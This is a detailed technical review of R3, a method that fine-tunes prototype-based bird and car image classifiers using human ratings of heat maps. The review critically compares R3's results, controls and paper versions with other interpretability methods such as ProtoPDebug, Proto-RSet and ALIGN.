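The remedy is to retrain the network with the original ProtoPNet loss, which includes the penalty for wrong answers and the separation cost that pushes prototypes away from the patches of other species. In their slides, Li and colleagues describe this step as identical to the original training, which would include projection. Projection moves each prototype back onto an actual patch, which is needed because reweighing may have left prototypes between patches, where they match no actual picture. In the second version of the paper, retraining takes 20 epochs (passes through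 the training photographs), compared with up to 100 for the original training.

Retraining uses the same loss that produced the water prototypes, with no reward term. Most ducks in the training photographs are still on water, so a prototype could in principle drift back to water. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training for accuracy might make the explanations worse again, but they report that the improvements largely last.

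They attribute the accuracy to retraining, which aligns the network with the new prototypes. The prototypes most likely stay on the bird because training mostly makes small adjustments. If a prototype starts on a duck's head, training will find ways to reduce the loss near the head, and the prototype would have to pass through a region of poor matches to get back to the water. If so, R3 works mainly by giving the network a better starting point, and much longer retraining could undo some of the benefit.

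### How this differs from RLHF

R3 shares the first two stages of RLHF, but the third is quite different. In RLHF on a language model, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to produce varied answers so that the algorithm can learn which kinds score well. A ProtoPNet doesn't sample, so the same photograph always gives the same heat maps. R3 instead edits the stored prototypes directly.

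Li and colleagues write that R3 "doesn't rely on any formal RL algorithms" and uses the rewards to guide a search for meaningful prototypes. They argue that formal reinforcement learning may not be necessary, citing evidence that simpler ways of fine-tuning can give similar gains. Reward-weighted training, including work on image generators, inspired the reweighing objective. In this kind of training, a reward sets how much each example counts.

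RLHF on language models also usually includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. This is because the reward model is only reliable on the sort of answers that people rated. If the policy moves too far, it may produce strange answers that score well but nobody would like.

Li and colleagues describe no such penalty in R3. The danger is similar, since nobody has rated the new prototypes' heat maps, but R3 optimizes much less strongly against the reward model. Reselection stops at the first acceptable patch, reweighing only makes small moves, prototypes with decent rewards stay as they are, and retraining doesn't use the reward. These limits partly serve the same purpose as a penalty, although they don't test whether a new heat map resembles any that the raters saw.

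The only link Li and colleagues draw to reinforcement learning is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, the choice between trying actions with unknown results and repeating those that have worked best so far. The paper's second version treats reselection as exploration and reweighing as exploitation. The final version treats the whole R2 step, including reweighing, as exploration, and retraining as exploitation.

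The earlier version is closer to the usual meaning, because reselection tries random patches while reweighing moves towards patches that already have high rewards. But it also says that reweighing improves "already high-quality prototypes", which its own rule excludes. The final version has a worse problem, because retraining doesn't use the rewards and so can't exploit what the R2 step learned about them.

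Even reselection is exploration only in a loose sense, and "random search with a minimum score" is a more accurate name. An exploring system gives up some reward now for information that improves its later choices. R3 gives up only computing time when it tests a patch, and it doesn't use the scores of rejected patches to decide where to look next.

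## What did the method do to accuracy and explanation scores, and at what cost?

Li and colleagues ran R3 on six versions of ProtoPNet. Five have ten prototypes per species, each with a different underlying network. The sixth uses VGG-19 with five prototypes per species. They trained each version five times on bird photographs from CUB-200-2011 and measured it as an ordinary ProtoPNet, after the R2 step, and after retraining. They also tested an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks.

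### Accuracy

The table shows the percentage of test photographs that two of the networks and the ensemble classified correctly, according to the final version of the paper.

| Network (prototypes per species) | ProtoPNet | After R2 | After retraining | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (10) | 77.58 | 50.41 | 79.60 | +2.02 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 79.75 | 62.75 | 79.48 | −0.27 |
| Ensemble | 82.92 | 70.46 | 84.37 | +1.45 |

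The R2 step lowers VGG-19's accuracy by 27 percentage points, and retraining raises it to two points above where it started. On the test set of about 5,800 photographs, that means the network identifies roughly 117 more birds correctly than it did originally. DenseNet-161 ends up identifying about 16 fewer than it did before the process.

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that R3 "consistently improves both the interpretability and the predictive accuracy" of ProtoPNet. DenseNet-161 is an exception on accuracy, though the loss is small enough to be chance. Its accuracy also fell slightly in the second version of the paper, from 78.21 to 78.04, but the five runs varied by more than that. R3 seems to have left this network's accuracy on birds about the same.

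### Explanation scores

Li and colleagues score explanations in two ways. One is the average reward, which is the average rating the reward model gives the classifier's heat maps on test photographs. Its mean over the six networks rises from 0.47 to 0.60. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because the method uses the same reward model to choose which prototypes to replace and which replacements to accept.

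Activation precision is the better check because it doesn't involve the reward model. CUB-200-2011 comes with masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird, and activation precision measures how much of a prototype's activation falls inside the mask. Li and colleagues use a variant that weights each pixel by its activation. If a heat map highlights three pixels with strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the weakest lies on a branch, counting pixels gives a precision of 67%, while weighting them by strength gives 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

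R3 raises average activation precision from 73.22 to 86.83. This roughly halves the share of activation that misses the bird, from about 27% to about 13%.

The measure is still similar to the raters' own scoring, since their rubric also scored the share of the highlighted region on the bird. The result therefore confirms that the reward model learned the rubric and that R3 transferred it to the classifier. It doesn't show whether heat maps on the bird give people a more accurate understanding of the classifier.

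### Cars and newer prototype networks

The bird results could have been specific to one dataset or to the 2018 ProtoPNet design, so the appendices to the final version include tests on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, and on two improved prototype networks.

| Test | ProtoPNet or variant | After R2 | After retraining | Average reward | Activation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, ensemble of six | 90.39 | 73.42 | 91.57 | 0.72 to 0.86 | no masks available |
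| ProtoPFormer, local prototypes | 84.27 | 71.79 | 85.31 | 0.59 to 0.70 | 86.63 to 89.36 |
| ProtoPNet with two added modules | 85.03 | 72.89 | 85.82 | 0.68 to 0.74 | 89.21 to 92.88 |

(The reward for cars is the average of the six individual networks.)

All six car networks gained accuracy, by between 0.56 and 1.98 points. DenseNet-161 gained 1.29, so the network itself doesn't seem to be the reason it failed to improve on birds. The evidence on explanations is weaker for cars because, without masks, the reward is the only score. The ensemble reached 91.57%, about the same as the 91.4% that Chen and colleagues reported in their original paper for a combined ProtoPNet without human feedback.

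ProtoPFormer builds prototypes on a vision transformer, a type of image network. It has global prototypes for the whole object and local ones for details, and R3 improved both. The last row is a version of ProtoPNet that Huang and colleagues modified after they found that few of its prototypes stood for a single body part. They added two modules. One brings spatial information from the network's early layers into the late ones, and the other lets a prototype add only to the score of its own species.

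R3 raises activation precision by about 3 to 4 points in these two models, compared with nearly 14 for the plain ProtoPNets, because these two have much less room to improve. Even without R3, a single modified ProtoPNet scores 85.03% on accuracy, higher than the R3 ensemble, and 89.21 on activation precision, higher than the R3 average. Changing the architecture therefore looks like the better first step, with R3 adding a smaller gain.

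These tests also measure the two halves of the R2 step, reselection and reweighing, separately. In the modified ProtoPNet, reselection lowers accuracy from 85.03 to 75.30, and reweighing then lowers it to 72.89. ProtoPFormer loses about 11 points to reselection and 1.6 to reweighing. Most of the temporary loss in accuracy therefore comes from reselection, which replaces prototypes.

### What changed between versions

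In the abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2023, Li and colleagues reported that R3 lowered the accuracy of individual networks and that accuracy rose only when they combined several R3 networks in an ensemble. In the published abstract a year later, they reported that accuracy improved consistently. Between the two versions, they hired workers to do the rating they had done themselves, and changed the set of networks, the measures and the baselines.

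The change of measures matters most for judging what R3 achieved. The first version of the paper reported a consistency measure called class mismatch, which R3 barely improved in networks with ten prototypes per species. The second version replaced it with activation precision, and the final paper doesn't include class mismatch either. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues name two faults in ProtoPNet: some prototypes land on the background, and some highlight several body parts. The published scores address the first fault, but class mismatch was the only direct measure they had used for the second.

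The baselines moved as well.

| Before R3 and after retraining | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (10), accuracy | 73.78 to 75.34 | 77.58 to 79.60 |
| DenseNet-161 (10), accuracy | 78.21 to 78.04 | 79.75 to 79.48 |
| Ensemble, accuracy | 80.95 to 82.86 | 82.92 to 84.37 |
| Average reward | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Average activation precision | 43.18 to 63.41 | 73.22 to 86.83 |

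The 73.78% baseline for VGG-19 in R3's second version was weak compared with other groups' results. Chen and colleagues had reported 78.0% for a ProtoPNet on VGG-19. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained their own, got 76.39%, or 79.24% with a variant of VGG-19 that includes batch normalisation (a standard way of stabilising training). Even after R3, the network scored lower than either group's ordinary ProtoPNet. The same was true of ResNet-34, which reached 78.80% after R3, compared with 79.2% for Chen and colleagues and 79.58% for Hoffmann and colleagues, both without R3.

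The final version fixes this for VGG-19. Its baseline of 77.58% is in line with what others have found, and R3 still adds two points, so the result is much more believable than the earlier one.

The 30-point jump in baseline activation precision is harder to explain. VGG-19's accuracy rose by less than four points between the versions, and better training alone seems unlikely to have changed the heat maps that much. Li and colleagues probably changed how they compute the measure, in which case the two columns can't be compared. The gain within each column is still large.

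Explanation scores improved by a wide margin in both versions, and this gain is probably reliable. The effect on accuracy went from negative to positive as the details changed, and it is probably small and dependent on the setup.

### Is there a lasting trade-off?

Li and colleagues argue that better explanations don't reduce accuracy in the end. They label the figure on this trade-off "qualitative" in their slides, so the evidence for this claim has to come from the tables.

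If there were a trade-off between explanation quality and accuracy, the networks whose explanations improved most should have gained the least accuracy. The second version of the paper has the figures for all six networks.

| Network (prototypes per species) | Gain in activation precision | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 30.25 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 27.17 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 18.29 | 1.56 |
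| ResNet-50 (10) | 16.83 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 14.84 | −0.17 |
| VGG-19 (5) | 14.00 | 2.19 |

The two columns are only weakly correlated (about 0.16), and six networks are too few to draw a conclusion from that. DenseNet-121 had the largest improvement in activation precision and also gained accuracy, while DenseNet-161 improved much less in activation precision and did not gain accuracy.

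Retraining involved a slight trade-off between reward and accuracy in three of the six networks. The average reward fell, for example from 0.57 to 0.54 in DenseNet-161, while accuracy recovered by 9 to 25 points. The losses in reward were small compared with the gains from the R2 step, and activation precision rose during retraining in two of those three networks. But every measurement was taken at the end of a short retraining run of 20 epochs. Nobody has reported what happens to the explanations after 100, so the data don't show whether the improvements last.

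Li and colleagues also note that human feedback could reduce accuracy. A ProtoPNet may rely on texture or contrast that helps it classify images but looks wrong to a person, and the reward model would then penalise a useful prototype. The results so far suggest that this is rare in bird classification, or that retraining makes up for any lost accuracy.

*This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, had similar results. It used an automated search to tune the settings of prototype networks, first for accuracy alone and then for accuracy together with a prototype score. The score averages how few prototypes the model needs, how little they react to noise in the image, and how reliably each one matches the same body part. Tuning for both raised the score by 2.8 to 15.9 points and changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. The study also found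 many models that were equally accurate but had very different prototype scores. It therefore seems possible to improve explanations a lot with little loss of accuracy, and R3 is one way to do so.

### The missing control

A network trained with R3 gets 20 more epochs than its baseline, and some of the accuracy gain could come from those epochs. Giving an ordinary ProtoPNet the same extra training without the R2 step would test this, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

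This worry is plausible. Chen and colleagues note that one can repeat ProtoPNet's training stages, so another round is normal. The accuracy of these networks also depends heavily on how carefully people train them. Willard and colleagues list 81.1% for the original ProtoPNet on ResNet-50. They reached 86.4% by tuning its settings and replacing distance with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. That gain of about five points is more than twice the largest gain R3 made on any bird network in the tables above. Willard and colleagues warn that researchers may be crediting new methods with gains that come from better tuning.

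Choosing which model to report can matter as much. Li and colleagues say in the second version that they report the best-performing model from training, but not whether they picked it using the test photographs or a separate validation set. Willard and colleagues tried both, and picking on the test set raised measured accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points. That would inflate R3's baseline too, so much of the effect should cancel out, but R3 could still gain more because retraining gives it a second set of epochs to choose from.

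The control also matters for the trade-off. If 20 extra epochs alone would have raised VGG-19's accuracy by three points, then R3, which raised it by two, would have lowered accuracy by one point relative to the control.

The control matters much less for the explanation scores, because most of their improvement comes before the extra training starts. In the second version, activation precision rises from 43.18 to 59.93 in the R2 step and then to 63.41 in retraining, so R2 accounts for about five sixths of the gain.

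### How many ratings it takes

In the closest thing to a control, Li and colleagues trained weaker reward models on fewer ratings and ran all of R3 with each. The ensemble scores 82.92% without R3.

| Rated heat maps | Ensemble accuracy after R3 | Change from no R3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.69 | −5.23 |
| 200 | 80.15 | −2.77 |
| 300 | 83.06 | +0.14 |
| 400 | 84.03 | +1.11 |
| 500 | 84.37 | +1.45 |

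A poor reward model makes the classifier worse. With 100 ratings, the classifier ends up five points below the original, even after retraining. A straight line between the second and third rows crosses the original's 82.92 at about 295 ratings, so the break-even point is roughly 300. Li and colleagues say R3 starts to improve the original at that point, but the gain there is half the variation between runs.

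Accuracy rises by nearly seven points as the reward model improves, which is partial evidence that the reward matters. Every row includes retraining, so if retraining alone explained the gains, accuracy should be similar in every row.

The experiment can't show whether using a good reward model works better than leaving the prototypes alone and training for longer, because it compares good updates with bad ones. A bad update could do damage that 20 epochs of training can't repair. If the weaker reward models also scored heat maps lower overall, the fixed thresholds would have made R3 replace more prototypes, so part of the damage might come from the number of replacements rather than their quality.

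### Time, tuning and longer explanations

The method needs little human labour. If each of the 4,200 judgements takes ten seconds, which is a guess, they add up to less than twelve hours. But the first 300 rated heat maps only bring the ensemble back to its starting accuracy, the next 100 add about a point, and the last 100 add a third of a point.

The labour also doesn't transfer to new kinds of images. Moving from birds to cars required a new reward model, and a hospital that wanted to use R3 on X-rays would presumably need ratings from people who can read them. The six bird networks do share one reward model, so the labour per network falls as more networks use it.

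The extra computing time is a smaller drawback. R3 adds roughly 45% to the training time. On a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, training a ProtoPNet took about 10 hours, the R2 step took another 90 minutes for a network with ten prototypes per species, and retraining took about 3 hours. The search that Willard and colleagues ran needed no raters, but it took 12 days of computing for each model they tuned, on somewhat slower processors.

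It is harder to judge how much of a drawback the thresholds are. The six bird networks needed 18 of them in total. Setting them from the rewards is better than choosing them by test accuracy, but it is unclear how sensitive the results are to the exact values.

The ensemble gave the most accurate result on birds in the main experiments, but its explanations also take the longest to check. In the second version, it combines four networks, each with ten prototypes per species. A full account of why it called a bird a merganser would involve 40 merganser prototypes and 40 heat maps, compared with ten of each for a single ProtoPNet.

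## Is a reward model better than other ways of using human judgement?

In R3, people rate a prototype that falls on open water. Several methods skip the rating and let people forbid the prototype. Others train on outlines of the object, or on only the usual labels. Li and colleagues compare R3 only with the networks it started from, so we can compare it with these methods only indirectly.

### Forbidding a prototype

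*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method that lets a user veto prototypes directly. The user looks at each prototype's heat map on the five or ten training photographs it matches most strongly. If a heat map covers something irrelevant, the user forbids it, and the program cuts out the box holding 95% of the activation. The veto can apply to one class or to all classes. The user can also mark a good prototype as valid.

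The network then trains further with two extra terms in its loss. The forgetting loss is the highest similarity between any of a species' prototypes and any cut-out forbidden for that species, averaged over all species. Suppose a merganser has two prototypes, with similarities of 4.0 and 0.5 to a forbidden patch of water. The merganser contributes 4.0 to the average, so training pushes the first prototype away from the water and leaves the other alone. The remembering loss instead raises the lowest similarity between a species' prototypes and its valid cut-outs. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until the user finds nothing more to forbid.

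This has a clear advantage over R3. The veto stays in the loss while the network trains for accuracy, so a prototype that drifts back to the same water is penalised, whereas R3's retraining has no such term. The user also keeps judging the network as it changes, which Christiano and colleagues found necessary with their Atari-playing agents. But a veto only covers backgrounds the user has already seen. In one test, the user vetoed tree branches for a species, and the network started using a chain instead.

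That test used five bird species with two prototypes each, chosen from a shortlist of 20 because backgrounds misled a ProtoPNet most on them. Debugging raised the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.62. It raised activation precision from 0.68 to 0.88. The gain would presumably be smaller over all 200 species, since Bontempelli and colleagues picked the worst cases. After debugging, the two prototypes of each species had almost identical precision, which was true of only three species before. They may now be on the same part of the bird, in which case debugging replaced a background prototype with a duplicate.

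ProtoPDebug had a larger effect on chest X-rays, where classifiers tend to recognise COVID-19 from annotations on the X-ray and traces of how the hospital took the image. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 7,390 negative and 250 positive X-rays and tested on images from other collections, where four rounds of debugging raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. That is still far too low for a diagnostic tool, but the gain shows how much the original performance depended on clues that didn't carry over to other hospitals.

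The amount of labour depends on the size of the network. With ten prototypes and five photographs for each, a user judges 50 heat maps a round. A full bird ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, so a round would require 10,000 heat maps, compared with 4,200 ratings in total for R3. A user can probably judge five heat maps of one prototype at a glance, so the difference in hours may be small. But the user has to start again with every new network, whereas R3's six bird networks share one reward model.

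### Removing prototypes without retraining

With ProtoPDebug, the user has to wait while the network trains. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, remove most of the wait by preparing many good models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. Finding it for a whole neural network is infeasible, so they freeze the convolutional layers and the prototypes, vary only the weights of the linear layer, and let each prototype count only towards its own species.

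With everything else frozen, the loss has a single lowest point, and close to that point it rises roughly like a bowl. Write w* for the best weights, H for the matrix that describes how steeply the bowl curves, and θ for the highest loss allowed, usually 10% above the minimum. The set then contains every w for which

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*).

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. Suppose two prototypes have best weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the loss has a curvature of 2 in each direction, the prototypes don't interact, and the loss may rise by at most 0.2. Removing the weaker prototype raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.3², or 0.09, which is within the limit. Removing the stronger one raises it by 1.0, so the program reports that it can't be removed. In real networks, prototypes interact, and other weights change to compensate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly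 doubled the weight of another.

The method, Proto-RSet, takes under 20 minutes to prepare and at most a few seconds per removal. To test it with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that relied on the squares. They recruited participants online to remove prototypes that focused on the squares, and kept data from 31 who did the task acceptably. They then used four methods to apply each participant's removals.

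| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the linear layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet is about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. It is only six minutes faster than retraining the linear layer, with no real difference in accuracy. However, the penalty used in retraining doesn't force the weights of removed prototypes to zero, so those prototypes can still influence the answer.

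The participants reviewed 1,509 prototypes in 33.6 minutes on average, or about 1.3 seconds each. They removed an average of 80.8 (standard deviation 44.6), although Donnelly and colleagues counted only 27 as clearly confounded. So people disagreed widely even about something as obvious as a coloured square, and most removed too many. This supports averaging six raters, as R3 does and none of the veto methods do.

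Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the program blocked removal of the tenth. When they removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%. A human rater would presumably have scored that prototype low, and R3 would have replaced it. This is the danger that Li and colleagues warn of, and R3 does not check for it before changing a prototype.

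Proto-RSet's guarantee covers only the loss on the training photographs, and only as far as the bowl approximates that loss well. Because the prototypes are frozen, the method can't move one from the water to the duck. If a user's demands rule out every model, the program adds random patches from the training photographs as new candidate prototypes, much like R3's reselection without the reward filter. The two methods could be combined by using a reward model to screen those patches.

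### Marking the right pixels

People can outline the part of each image that matters instead of judging prototypes. Barnett and colleagues did this in 2021 with IAIA-BL, a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms, for which experts marked the relevant areas. Its loss, as Bontempelli and colleagues give it, penalises prototypes of the correct class for activating outside the marked area and prototypes of other classes for activating anywhere. If a prototype of the correct class activates at 2.0 inside the marked area and at 0.3 and 0.4 in two places outside it, the penalty is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, and the activation inside adds nothing to it.

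Bontempelli and colleagues tested IAIA-BL against ProtoPDebug on five bird species, three of which had coloured squares in their training photographs but not in their test photographs. ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without any squares after only three vetoes, each forbidding a square. IAIA-BL did no better than a plain ProtoPNet with three outlined photographs, and it still fell short of the network trained without squares when every training photograph was outlined. Forbidding a square applies to all photographs, whereas an outline applies only to the one it is drawn on.

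The setup suits vetoes well because each species had one false clue that looked the same every time, whereas real water and foliage vary. Bontempelli and colleagues also kept the penalty weight that IAIA-BL used on mammograms, after other values gave inconsistent results. The comparison is good evidence that vetoes take less labour, but weak evidence that outlines work worse in general.

Outlines also work with ordinary classifiers, which have no prototypes. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed that a person mark the irrelevant pixels and that the loss penalise the classifier for depending on them. They measure dependence by the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and penalise its square. A gradient of 0.5 on a branch adds 0.25 to the penalty, and any gradient on the bird adds nothing. Unlike redrawing a saliency map, this penalty changes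 the classifier, because the gradients depend on its weights.

Researchers disagree about how training on human explanations affects accuracy. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that training image models to imitate human explanations made their strategies more human-like and, to his surprise, made them more accurate. He also reports that heat maps did little to help real users understand models in complex situations but were good enough to reveal biases in simple ones. Water behind a duck is a simple case, so R3's choice of task is sensible.

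Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They trained a network to label photographs of individual people as male or female, a task where classifiers often rely on background objects or clothing. They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with CAIPI, which makes extra copies of a photograph with the same label but distorts the irrelevant area differently in each, so that the classifier can't learn much from it. They also tried combining the two.

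The original network was 74.58% accurate. Accuracy was between 68.4% and 72.4% with the penalty alone, and between 64.4% and 75.4% with CAIPI. Only two of the 22 runs beat the original, the better one by less than a percentage point, or about two of the 257 test photographs. The CAIPI run whose heat maps best matched the person's outline, with an overlap score of 0.50 against 0.32 originally, was only 66.1% accurate. In most runs the errors were split slightly more evenly between men and women, but the shift from 46:54 to 48:52 is only one or two photographs.

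Satriani and colleagues simulated human feedback with existing outlines, so careless raters can't have caused the accuracy loss. The small training set of about 1,200 photographs may have caused it, or the background may have carried real information about the label. R3's networks also lost accuracy when their prototypes left the background, but they regained it in retraining. Penalties that stay on throughout training don't give networks this chance to recover.

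### When the guidance is poor

Outlines take time to draw, so researchers have started to use segmentation models, which outline objects automatically. Hong, Chen and colleagues argued in *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026) that a classifier can do worse with poor outlines than with none. A general segmentation model isn't built for the classifier's task, and in one example it outlined the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs.

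ALIGN trains a small network to draw the masks while the classifier learns. This masking network is trained to highlight an area that makes the classifier confident when it sees only that area and unsure when it sees only the rest. The classifier is trained to make its saliency map resemble the mask. The table shows accuracy on eight sets of photographs without guidance, with masks from the segmentation model SAM, and with ALIGN's learned masks.

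| Photographs | No guidance | SAM masks | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 90.54 |
| Average | 82.8 | 82.1 | 84.2 |

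SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets. Hong and colleagues write next to these figures that outside masks improve performance over no guidance, but for accuracy this is true on only two sets. The figures fit the paper's main argument better than that sentence does. The average loss is under a point, however, so it is safer to conclude that poor masks are useless than that they do serious harm.

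This work used outlines drawn by a machine, so it provides little direct evidence about human raters. A closer parallel is that R3 loses accuracy when its reward model has too few ratings to learn from. Both results suggest that guidance has to be fairly good before it is worth using. ALIGN's success also shows that guidance needn't come from people, because its masks come only from the class labels.

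Hong and colleagues prove that, on familiar data, the best model that uses only part of the object can't beat the best model that uses all of it. This applies to R3: if raters consistently favour heads over plain feathers, and the prototypes shift towards heads as a result, the classifier may lose markings it needs to tell similar species apart.

### Improving prototypes without people

Better architecture and tuning also improve prototypes, without adding human labour. PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) learns its prototypes by self-supervision, comparing two altered copies of the same photograph and learning to match the same patch to the same prototype in both. This method aims to reduce inconsistency in prototypes, which R3's ratings don't capture.

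Willard and colleagues used an automated search to tune their networks, which they named ProtoPNeXt. Donnelly and colleagues used the same kind of search on their starting networks to choose settings such as the number of prototypes per species (8 to 16), the weights of the cluster and separation costs, and the weight of a term that discourages prototypes from resembling one another. The search took 72 hours on a graphics processor for each network. R3's update and retraining need much less computing, at under five hours.

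Tuning doesn't remove the need for a human check, at least when the search scores only accuracy. After 48 hours of such tuning, nearly half of the skin-lesion network's prototypes were still off the lesion or redundant. A search that also scores the prototypes, like the one Willard and colleagues ran, might have found a better network, but somebody would still have had to decide what counts as a good prototype.

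### Could masks replace the ratings?

R3's rubric mostly measures how much of the highlighted region lies on the bird. With the masks in CUB-200-2011, a short program could calculate that share exactly for every heat map, without raters or a reward model. The program would also avoid the reward model's ranking errors.

At first sight, the published results suggest that the reward model and activation precision measure different things. Across the six bird networks, the correlation between average reward and activation precision is about −0.25 before R3 and −0.43 after it. ResNet-34 ends with the highest precision, 92.23, and ties for the lowest reward, 0.54. Six networks are too few to make much of a negative correlation, but it would be strongly positive if the two scores measured the same thing. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their activation precision covering only the hottest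 5% of the heat map, while raters look at the whole warm region.

That explanation makes the ratings less necessary, because a program can just as easily measure overlap across the whole warm region. A mask can't supply the optional point that raters add or subtract for how characteristic the body part is. Li and colleagues don't report how often raters used this adjustment, or how R3 performs without it.

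Satriani and colleagues' experiment shows why this kind of judgement could matter. Their outlines covered the whole person, including clothing, so a classifier that judged gender by a dress would pass the overlap test perfectly, but a human rater could mark its heat map down. With birds, a rater could likewise prefer a heat map that highlights a distinctive head to one that highlights plain belly feathers, though few of the people rating heat maps for R3 are likely to know which parts distinguish one sparrow from another.

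Li and colleagues defend ratings mostly on practical grounds. Raters don't need to be experts, and about 300 rated heat maps are enough to break even, whereas outlining all the training birds would mean marking around 6,000 photographs. The trained reward model can also measure the quality of other networks' heat maps on birds that nobody has outlined, and people with different preferences could train different reward models. But outlining a bird doesn't take expertise either, and Li and colleagues haven't tested personal reward models. Their argument that ratings take less work is stronger, since R3 improved the car networks without any masks.

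Segmentation models may weaken that argument, since they can now outline a car at almost no cost. But Hong and colleagues' results show that these outlines need checking, and a person who checks whether an outline covers the car is doing much the same work as R3's raters.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. Donnelly and colleagues cite R3 but compare their method with ProtoPDebug, and neither Hong and colleagues nor Satriani and colleagues compare theirs with R3. The most useful experiment would be to run R3's three steps on the bird photographs twice, once with the learned reward and once with a score calculated from the masks. If the two did equally well, ratings would be worth collecting only where good masks are missing.

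## Which other kinds of explanation have been scored or trained on human preference?

A mask can show whether a heat map lies on a bird, but nobody can draw a mask for a decision tree or a list of concepts. The most direct way to evaluate these explanations is to involve people. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 for evaluating interpretability with people because the term is hard to express mathematically. Li and colleagues cite that argument when they introduce R3. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) also cites it, and used human measurements to choose between models five years before R3.

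### Timing people as they predict a model's answer

Lage and colleagues didn't ask people whether they liked an explanation. They showed participants a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in a label, along with the details of one case. The participants had to work out which label the tree would give, and the researchers timed them. They took a shorter time to mean a more interpretable tree. For a model M and a case x,

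score(x, M) = time cap − mean response time,

or zero if the mean is above the cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. The score for the whole model is the average over a sample of cases.

This average serves as a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses how much weight a model deserves before anyone looks at the data, and the likelihood expresses how well the model fits the data. The best model maximises the product

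p(data | M) × p(M).

Ordinary training often includes a prior of this kind. For example, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero amounts to a prior in favour of simple models. Lage and colleagues instead base the prior on measured response times. Their likelihood is the same for every model above an accuracy threshold, so only the prior separates those models, and the method picks the one that people can predict fastest.

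Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and another 500 to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Testing every tree on people would take far too long. If seven people each answered eight questions per tree, one set of 500 would require 28,000 answers.

They used a Gaussian process to avoid most of this work. This statistical method estimates unmeasured values from measured ones and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Here it assumes that people take about the same time on trees that rely on the same features. After each quiz, the program subtracts the uncertainty from the estimated time for every untested tree and picks the tree with the lowest result. If it estimates 25 seconds for tree A, give or take 2, and 28 seconds for tree B, give or take 6, the results are 23 and 22. People see tree B next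 because there is a better chance that they will be very fast on it. The search stopped after ten trees. With two more trees for comparison, each participant answered 96 questions.

It would take less effort to choose the tree with the fewest branches than to ask people. Lage and colleagues tested this in simulation with four automatic measures of simplicity, such as the number of nodes in the tree and the average number of steps to a label. They treated one measure as what people want and optimised another. The tree that scored best on the second measure often ranked badly on the first. Using the right measure on a small sample of cases could work better than using the wrong one on many.

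This is a good argument for R3's ratings and against masks if people care about something other than overlap with the bird. The simulation can't show whether they do, but Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

In the experiments with people, response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets and ended up close to those for the trees that scored best on the automatic measures. The search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees that use few features on the census data. It had no access to these measures, so the result suggests that people find different things easy in different tasks.

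The evidence is thin, though. Seven machine learning researchers took the census quizzes and nine took the mushroom quizzes, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The same people took every quiz, so some of the improvement could be practice. Lage and colleagues checked this with only one person, who was about two seconds faster after taking the same quiz ten times. They consider that small compared with the differences between trees.

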